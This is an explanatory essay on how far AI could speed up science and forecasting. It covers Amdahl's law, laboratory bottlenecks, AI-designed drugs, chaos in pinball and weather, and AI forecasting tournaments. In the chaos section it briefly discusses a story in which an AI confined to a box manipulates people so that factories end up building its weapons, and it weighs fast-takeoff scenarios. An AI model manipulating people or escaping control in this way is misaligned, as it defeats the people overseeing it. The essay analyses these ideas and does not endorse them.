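Experiments take time even when nothing goes wrong. On 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a vaccine. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Much of the time in between went on making doses, injecting 30,000 volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorisation, or less than 1%.

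Let *w* be the fraction of a project's time that goes on waiting for results, and suppose an AI does everything else *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

If waiting takes a quarter of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people finishes about three times as fast. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes just under four times as fast. Four is the limit, because even infinitely fast thought wouldn't shorten the waiting. In general, if waiting takes a fraction *w* of the time, the limit is 1/*w*.

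Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI assistants, where the speedup is limited by the work that still needs human thought rather than by waiting. It also mentions a well-known counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which extra processors can do a bigger job in the same time, even if they may not finish a fixed job much sooner.

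### How much of research is waiting?

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of mental work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work. Cells or animals need three of the laboratory months to grow, and nobody can shorten that time. The paper then supposes that a future AI does the mental work 100 times as fast and that robots do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times as fast.

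| | Ordinary laboratory | Laboratory with fast robots |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinkers | 36 months | 27.4 months |
| AI thinkers | 12.2 months | 3.6 months |

A brilliant AI that had to use today's laboratories would therefore finish about three times as fast as people. With the robots it would be ten times as fast, and the three months of growing would take up most of the remaining time. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the better published results on single tasks, and people rarely publish disappointing speed-ups, so the table shows what might be possible and isn't a forecast.

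Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects had taken 72 months on average, including 52 months of mental work. If that work had taken no time, the projects would still have lasted 20 months. Seven of the eight thought the assumed speed-up for running experiments was too high, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the speed-up assumed for that was too high as well. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging machines that nobody has used yet.

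Some of the time attributed to mental work is spent waiting for other people. Average times for ethics approval range from 50 to 138 days. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes projects that stall until somebody analyses the data or arranges to use equipment at another site. It suggests that AI could make discovery 100 times as fast, but this is a projection, and no laboratory has shown it for whole projects. Institutions could remove many of these delays by changing their rules, but they could not do the same for biological delays, such as the time a mouse takes to grow old.

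### Better experiments, and more of them at once

Suppose biologists have 60 candidate drugs against ageing, and a trial in mice takes three years. Testing the drugs one after another would take 180 years, but with enough mice they could test all 60 at once and finish in three. If they need the results of each round to design the next set of drugs, and need five rounds to find one that works, the programme takes 15 years. A superintelligence that chose better drugs might need only two rounds, which would take six years.

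Many of the impressive figures for automated laboratories come from running tests side by side. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and did 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist spending half a day on each experiment would have needed about 40 times as long, but the reactions weren't necessarily faster.

How much could an AI gain just by choosing better experiments? Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model. A researcher has a list of hypotheses, and a fraction *r* of them would pay off if tested. With probability β she picks the best one on the list, and otherwise she picks at random. Her chance of a productive pick is

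π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*.

A perfect chooser has β = 1 and always succeeds. If an ordinary researcher has β = 0.1 and 5% of the hypotheses are productive, her chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the perfect chooser makes progress about seven times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, her random picks succeed less often and the speed-up approaches 1/0.1, or ten. In this model, the perfect chooser can't be more than ten times as fast as this researcher, however hard the problem is.

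Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also ran simulations in which some hypotheses could be tested only after others had been confirmed. Each test took one unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world. The perfect chooser needed an average of 9.4 units to make all the progress it could in the digital world, and 902 in the physical one. This difference comes mostly from the assumed test times, since the perfect chooser needed about nine tests in either world. The ordinary researcher needed about 90, so the perfect chooser was nearly ten times as fast in both.

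The ceiling of ten also depends on how often Luuk assumed an ordinary researcher picks well. If that were only 1% of the time, the ceiling would be 100, and nobody has measured how often real scientists pick well. In one narrow area, AI has already improved the odds more than tenfold. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its model designed stuck to their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods. That doesn't make drug discovery 160 times as fast, since laboratories can also find antibodies by screening huge numbers at once.

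The model treats intelligence as skill in picking from a given list of hypotheses. A real scientist can think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, or see that one experiment would test several hypotheses together. As the theorem about causal links showed, ten well-designed experiments can replace 999 in the worst case. Luuk replies that more informative experiments would save only a constant factor, which the ceiling already includes. This seems wrong, because his perfect chooser still has to run a separate test for every hypothesis it confirms.

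The model also leaves out parallel tests. Luuk argues that these often can't shorten the wait for a decisive result, and that running many tests takes permission and resources. How much they help depends on how the discoveries build on one another. Nine laboratories could make nine independent discoveries in 100 units of time, but if each discovery needed the one before, all nine would take 900 units however many laboratories there were.

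Finally, Luuk assumes that the time a test takes stays constant. He accepts that better instruments could shorten later tests, though researchers would first have to develop and check the instruments. Better instruments are already speeding up some tests. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that keeps changing the ingredients flowing through a thin channel and measures the product as it goes, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle. The team reported collecting at least ten times as much data as the usual method does.

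A quicker test is useful only if it measures the right thing. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Biologists who wanted to replace the three-year mouse trial with a blood test would have to show that the test predicted how long the mice lived.

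### The returns to being smarter

Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, and the answer depends on how much land it has. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking in the same way how much more we could achieve with greater intelligence. A laboratory waiting for its cells to grow, for example, may gain little from another genius. Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

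He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At 100 times human speed, each copy would have the equivalent of about eight years to think during a one-month experiment. It could plan a response to every likely result and start the next experiment at once, but it would still have to wait a month for the result.

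Amodei nevertheless expects such AIs to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are methods for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them on small budgets, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than equipment. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams of AIs could work on them at once.

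Amodei's main example, CRISPR, is weaker than it looks. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. For much of that time, though, they knew only about the odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Experiments published in 2007 showed that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses, and in 2012 biologists showed that they could direct one of the system's enzymes to cut a chosen piece of DNA. A smarter biologist could have suggested those experiments years earlier, but somebody would still have had to do them. When the same people make several discoveries, that may also be partly because the first made it easier to get money and good students.

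Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent if each line of research needs a few slow rounds of experiments, but an AI can pursue an enormous number of lines at once. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, such as using cells in a dish to learn what researchers now need live animals to learn.

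Genewein and colleagues describe a limit on how fast AI could improve, which they call the "embodied bottleneck". It applies if AI runs into the abstraction barrier and has to form new concepts from raw observations, because it would then have to check those concepts against the physical world. An AI could propose a new law of physics quickly, but would have to wait for an experiment to confirm it. AI might then improve at the pace of laboratory science instead of computing. If existing concepts are enough to build much better AI, the bottleneck would slow this improvement very little.

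### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

A simulated mouse could live its whole life in a minute, which would remove most of the waiting. But in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that simulation would take AI far beyond people at most real tasks. He accepts that it was good enough to train OpenAI's robot hand to turn a cube, a fairly simple mechanical task, but driving is harder. By 2021 Waymo's driverless cars had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet they still had trouble following directions from police officers. Lee points out that a faithful simulation of an officer would have to include his brain as well as his arms.

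Lee's main argument is that a good simulator needs real data. Waymo could check its simulated traffic against millions of miles of actual driving, but an army planning an invasion can't stage practice invasions to see whether its war games are realistic. Rocket designers also don't know all the ways a rocket might fail. If they forget that fuel sloshes in the tank, they will probably leave the sloshing out of the simulator too, and the simulation won't show any problems it causes.

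Lee noted that Waymo's driverless taxis didn't carry passengers on freeways, but in November 2025 the company began offering freeway rides to the public. In February 2026 it described a new simulator, based on a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos. The simulator can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as meeting a tornado. So a simulator still needs data, but the data don't have to come from the task itself.

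In chemistry, computing is often a bigger problem than data. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter for a century. But just one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Describing those electrons directly, on a grid with ten points in each direction, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

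Chemists therefore use approximations. One property they want to predict is a material's band gap, which determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. A common fast method often gets it wrong by a factor of two. A method called GW comes much closer, though it can still be about 10% off. Its computing time rises with the fourth power of the number of electrons, instead of the third. Suppose a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with the fast method and 100 minutes with GW. For 1,000 electrons, the fast method would take 17 hours and GW two years. For 10,000, the fast method would take two years and GW 19,000 years.

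A superintelligence might invent better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they could get. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala on very accurate calculations for small molecules, which take a lot of computing power. On other small molecules, Skala came close to the accuracy of those calculations with a fraction of the computing. Its training data came mostly from computation, which took the place of much of the experimental work. But even a perfect method can't predict how a particular crystal will behave unless someone measures its impurities.

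Biologists have no equation for a cell that they could solve even approximately. Instead, they train neural networks on measurements of how cells respond to switching genes on or off, and hope the networks will predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models in 2025. For pairs of genes, none predicted the effects better than a crude rule that added up the effects of changing each gene alone. The Arc Institute in California reported the same year that State, a newer model trained on far more cells, did beat simple rules on several large datasets.

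Predicting protein shapes has gone much better. AlphaFold can now often replace months of laboratory work, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century. Also in 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The model had learned something about how genomes work, since random changes on that scale would almost certainly have produced no working viruses, but it couldn't predict which designs would succeed.

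### Robots at the bench

AI-run laboratories have already produced useful results. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described how GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein using the contents of broken-up cells. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. It needed only six rounds because it tested thousands of mixtures in each. The experiment covered one protein, and people still prepared the ingredients and improved the procedure.

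Delays outside the laboratory can use up much of the gain. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI-guided protein project that took six months, including the time materials spent in the post, compared with a usual six to twelve. The researchers who ran it thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two.

Robots also lack some of the practical know-how of experienced scientists. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) gives the example of a chemist who sees from a change of colour that a reaction has finished, or adjusts how she draws up a liquid because it is unusually thick. Most automated laboratories follow a list of instructions and cope badly when something unexpected happens. Until robots improve, an AI could order experiments from people. Drug companies already pay contract research organisations to do parts of their work, and *Agentic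 Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that such firms could do the same for AI scientists.

### Drugs designed by AI

The drug rentosertib shows what AI has and hasn't accelerated in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block in patients with a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to the company, it had a drug ready for further development after 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. That was in early 2021, and the first results on whether the drug might help patients did not appear in a journal until June 2025.

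The trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, their margins of error overlap, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

If trials and approval take eight years, cutting the earlier stage from five and a half years to one and a half shortens the whole process from 13.5 years to 9.5, making it only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, the process would have been only 1.7 times as fast.

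An AI could help more by choosing drugs that work, since most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If the success rate rose from one in ten to four in ten, the same number of trials would produce four times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked for such an improvement in drugs discovered with AI. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase of trials, 21 had succeeded, which is much better than usual. In the second phase, only four out of ten succeeded, which is about average.

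First-phase trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it. Those results depend largely on the molecule, which an AI can design carefully. Second-phase trials test whether the drug helps patients, which depends on whether the company was right about the cause of the disease. The numbers are very small, but they fit the view that AI has so far improved chemistry more than the understanding of illness.

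Later results are mixed too. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. More than half the patients who took it had improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks. Its designers had used detailed simulations of how candidate molecules would stick to their target, but they already had good evidence from genetics that the target mattered. In May 2025 Recursion, a company that uses AI to find new uses for compounds, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early signs that it worked had faded when patients took it for longer.

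Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A quick calculation supports him. If half of all patients recover without treatment, researchers need nearly 400 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises the recovery rate to 60%, but only about 20 to show that it raises the rate to 90%. A superintelligence that found very effective drugs could therefore prove their benefits in much smaller trials. But it would still need thousands of patients to rule out a serious side effect that affects one person in a thousand, and years to find out whether the benefit lasts.

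### AI research as a test case

Biology does not seem to be the only thing holding AI back. Experiments in AI research run on computers, yet that research does not appear to have sped up enormously. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had made a program for training a small language model run about 52 times as fast. But in September the company said it had seen no sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress.

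These two reports are compatible. The figure of 52 is the improved program's speed relative to the version the AI was given, which a skilled engineer would also have made faster. Even if AI did some kind of work 52 times as fast as people, by Amdahl's law the whole project would double in speed only if that work had taken up at least 51% of the time. The rest of AI research includes deciding what to try and waiting for training runs, which can last for weeks.

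Genewein and colleagues expect that waiting for experiments will limit digital researchers too, because the experiments they have to run keep getting larger. Research may also get harder as a field matures. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI company could increase its number of artificial researchers 20-fold within hours or weeks, whereas people take years to train.

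### How fast could a takeoff be?

These limits affect forecasts of a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in a very short time. Bostrom defines it as taking minutes, hours or days, and in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less. If the AI needed radically new physical technology for this, it would have to complete every slow experiment the technology depended on. An AI that designed better chips, for example, would have to wait about three months for a factory to make each batch.

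Luuk argues that people who expect a fast takeoff often assume both that the AI will be far better than humans at research and that the research will take little time. In one of his simulations, most of the knowledge already existed and there were no useless hypotheses. The superintelligent researcher, which picked the best hypothesis 90% of the time, finished in 12 steps and the ordinary one in 22, so it was only 1.8 times as fast. When he added three useless hypotheses for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary researcher slowed to 98 steps. The superintelligent one still took 13. So a large advantage over people doesn't mean the work gets done quickly. Luuk accepts that an AI could advance very fast where it can run all its tests on a computer.

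Takeoff over several years is much easier to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that 1,000 times as much research effort by AI would produce more than a century of technological progress in a decade. It then raises the requirement to 10,000 times as much effort, to allow for physical experiments and building equipment, and still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

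Extra effort can make up for slow experiments only if it leads to ways to shorten them, skip them or run them in parallel. By Amdahl's law, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time research takes now. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' imaginary project, waiting took up a twelfth, so a tenfold speedup is possible for research of that kind. It looks much less plausible for a treatment that has to be tested in patients for 20 years.

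Progress will probably be uneven for the same reason. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that mathematics and theoretical computer science will speed up first, and that other fields will follow as faster ways to test ideas become available. Software would be among the first to follow. An AI could be far better than people at finding flaws in computer systems before its first experiment on mice had produced results.

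## What would stay unpredictable to any intelligence?

Faster research would not make everything foreseeable. In a *chaotic system*, two slightly different starting states soon lead to completely different outcomes, because the difference grows exponentially. Laplace's intellect could predict such a system because it knows every position exactly, but the predictions of anyone who has to measure the starting state will eventually fail.

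### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger worked out a simple case in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. A pinball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is off its intended path by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted a little differently, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

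2*L*/*R* × *d* = 5*d*.

So every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk could miss it.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the error starts at ε, grows by a factor *g* at each bounce, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

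*N* = ln(Δ/ε) / ln *g*

bounces. The precision of the measurement appears only inside the logarithm. With *g* = 5 and Δ = 2 cm, the rule gives these horizons:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision makes the ball's path predictable for about four more bounces. Thinking harder doesn't extend the prediction, because the geometry is already easy. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people after eight bounces if it designed sharper cameras or machined the parts more precisely.

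AI Impacts also claims that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width, which overstates the limit. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the starting error for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could be about ten million times smaller, and the forecast would fail only after about 22 bounces. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil it earlier. Even without that jostling, the ten-million-fold smaller error would extend the forecast by only ten bounces.

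### Does unpredictability limit skill?

Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that some skills have a low ceiling, which even unlimited intelligence could not raise, and uses three games as examples. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. The best human chess players left a lot of room for improvement, and computers have surpassed them. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball is so hard that no player, human or artificial, can do it well.

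This limit applies to predicting particular events. Nobody can tell where a ball will be after 20 bounces, but it may be easy to work out what fraction of balls will have escaped by then. Heninger and Johnson grant that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistics. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

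Critics of the pinball argument object that it has little bearing on skill at pinball, since some people play far better than others. AI Impacts explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Experts can't predict a long run of bounces between the disks either, but this hardly affects their scores.

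A player who could touch the ball more often would not need to avoid the disks. Suppose a machine nudges the ball between bounces to within a tenth of a millimetre of a planned path, such as straight back and forth between two disks. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the machine corrects it again. The machine can keep the ball near the path indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. Engineers use this kind of fast feedback to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

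Sensitivity to small changes can even help a controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA wanted to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet, but the satellite had little fuel left. Small, well-timed burns took it past the Moon several times, and the Moon's gravity provided most of the change in its path. It reached the comet in 1985.

To control a system, the controller has to stay in contact with it, measure it quickly and be able to push it. Once contact stops, the errors grow as before. AI Impacts applies this to a familiar kind of story in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building the AI's weapons. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous. It is right about a plan that depends on every step and allows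 no corrections, but an AI that could keep talking to people would not need such a plan.

A planner can also choose a plan that works however the unpredictable part turns out. For example, a town can build a sea wall without being able to forecast next winter's storms.

Critics object more generally that if chaos ruled out planning by making prediction impossible, people could not plan either, yet they have sent astronauts to the Moon and back. To rule out a superintelligence that plans much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist. Chaos theory does not show that, and continued progress in science suggests it is false. AI Impacts agrees that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

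So chaos limits how well any intelligence can forecast, or do any task in which it acts once and then has to wait. How much chaos limits other skills depends on how often the agent can intervene and whether it can reach its goal in a more predictable way.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the chaotic system that people have measured most carefully. The usual claim is that nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that small errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

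In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small-scale errors in a weather forecast grow faster than large-scale ones. An error about one thundercloud grows within hours, whereas an error about a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days to grow. When forecasters measure finer details, the remaining error is at a smaller scale and grows faster, so each improvement gains them less time than the last. If errors of every size doubled in five days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by five days.

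A simple calculation shows where this leads. Suppose an error needs five days to spread from weather systems 2,000 km across to systems 4,000 km across. In one standard model of turbulence, each step between smaller sizes takes about 63% as long as the step above it. The total time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies is then

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The ten largest steps, which start from eddies 4 km across, take up all but about three hours of this. In such an atmosphere, perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 4 km would extend the forecast by about three hours. This limit is harsher than in pinball, where every thousandfold improvement adds another four bounces.

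The real atmosphere is more complicated than this model, but detailed simulations have given similar answers. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Heninger and Johnson observe that forecasts have improved linearly while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially. They suggest that the problem gets exponentially harder with each extra day.

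Vonich and Hakim questioned the two-week limit using GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, then repeatedly adjusted each starting state to make the forecast better fit the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the forecast error after ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days and had some skill until day 33.

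They could do this only because they already knew what the weather had been. The longer the forecast, the finer the corrections to the starting state had to be. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, was not precise enough to fit forecasts much longer than 14 days, and no weather station measures the air to seven digits. Vonich and Hakim say they cannot find such starting states in real time.

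The corrections reduced errors in the starting states, but much of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted the model instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This shrank the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so the remaining corrections are more likely to reflect the real atmosphere.

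Another reason to be cautious about using these models to test the limit is that they seem to lack the process that is supposed to cause it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. All four showed errors spreading to larger scales, but none reproduced the very fast early growth of small errors. The test covered only one starting date.

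Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of thunderclouds without following each one. One of their models could even run backwards, working out past weather with some skill for 6.5 days. That should be practically impossible with the real equations, because errors grow explosively when time is reversed. Versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward one hour at a time showed faster, more realistic error growth than those that step a whole day, but their forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that loss may come from running the network 24 times as often.

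Vonich and Hakim think small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case leaving them out of the models is justified. Their forecasts matched the real atmosphere for a month, which is hard to explain if no method can predict large-scale weather beyond two weeks. But a forecast that fits in hindsight may be impossible to pick out beforehand from the countless others that start almost identically. The two-week limit is now less certain, but nobody has yet used this method to make a detailed forecast in advance that beats it.

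History also suggests caution about such limits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40 years of records.

### Predicting people

Brains may be chaotic too. According to AI Impacts, small differences in the activity of neurons can grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in less than a second. It infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. This is too strong by the logarithmic rule, since a copy accurate to one part in a million would last about 14 times as long, but that is still only seconds. Yet people are often easy to predict without simulating their neurons, because they have habits, jobs and appointments.

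Social scientists have tested how well data predict the course of a life. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data included nearly 13,000 variables per family, gathered between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers held back some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

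The measure of accuracy, *R*², is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from always guessing the average. The best machine-learning methods barely outperformed a simple formula with four variables.

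This doesn't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle. The teams used the methods of 2017 and had data on only a few thousand families, with 13,000 variables to choose from. A better learner might also have benefited from background knowledge missing from the survey. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 families and concluded that part of the difficulty would remain even with far more data and better algorithms. For example, whether a parent is laid off when a child is 14 may depend on a decision that the employer had not made when the child was nine.

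### AI in forecasting tournaments

Questions about public events are a different test, because forecasters can read the latest news and update their answers. AI systems have improved very quickly at these questions. In early 2026, Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting competitions, had bots compete against ten of its professional forecasters. Both groups answered 99 questions similar to those in the wider bot tournament, which asked, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

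Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team and the professionals' forecasts into another. On its head-to-head scale, where zero means equal skill, the bot team scored −1.25 in 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03. The professionals looked stronger individually, with nine of the ten placing above every bot. In February, before these results were in, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

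On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months.

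ForecastBench provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs this test on a changing set of questions, announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable, and calls the recent tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. Its author, who works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, thinks the machines win mainly by doing more work. In half an hour, one of them can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

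Tests in about 2025 found AI systems significantly worse at forecasting when a question has a condition attached, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think they are still behind the best humans. This weakness matters for an agent that makes plans, because it needs to know what would happen if it acted. As with the mice and the protein, two events may go together without one causing the other.

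### Better than people, but how close to certain?

Winning a tournament shows that a forecaster was better than the other entrants. It doesn't show how much uncertainty is left. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance, given everything anyone could know at the time, is *p*, and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

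*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Suppose *p* is 70%. A human who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect 0.21. Over enough questions the perfect forecaster will certainly win, but only by 0.01, and its score will still be far from the 0 it would get by being certain and right every time. Three in ten of the events it gives a 70% chance will not happen. It has perfect *calibration*, meaning that it is right exactly as often as its stated confidence implies, but it isn't infallible.

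Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a question about oil prices or elections, so we can't tell how much of today's forecasting error comes from the first term and how much from the second. People differ enough in forecasting skill to show that the second term is often large. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which people with exceptional records, called *superforecasters*, judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The article also suggests that AI could eventually reveal the limit. If forecasts stopped improving as AI systems became more capable, the remaining error might be impossible to remove. But forecasts might also stop improving because all the systems rely on the same news, in which case a new source of data would improve them again.

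### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike storms, people can change their behavior in response to forecasts about them. Suppose an AI predicts that 80% of drivers will take a certain bridge tomorrow, and that this would be correct if the AI kept the forecast private. When it publishes the forecast, many drivers choose another route to avoid the traffic, and only 40% take the bridge.

Sometimes the forecaster can allow for this. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. In the bridge example, if the share of drivers who take the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5*x* when the forecast is *x*, a forecast of 53% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.53. But to find that number, the AI has to know how drivers respond to forecasts, and it may be able to learn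 this only by publishing some and watching what happens. Drivers can also respond differently after seeing a few forecasts fail.

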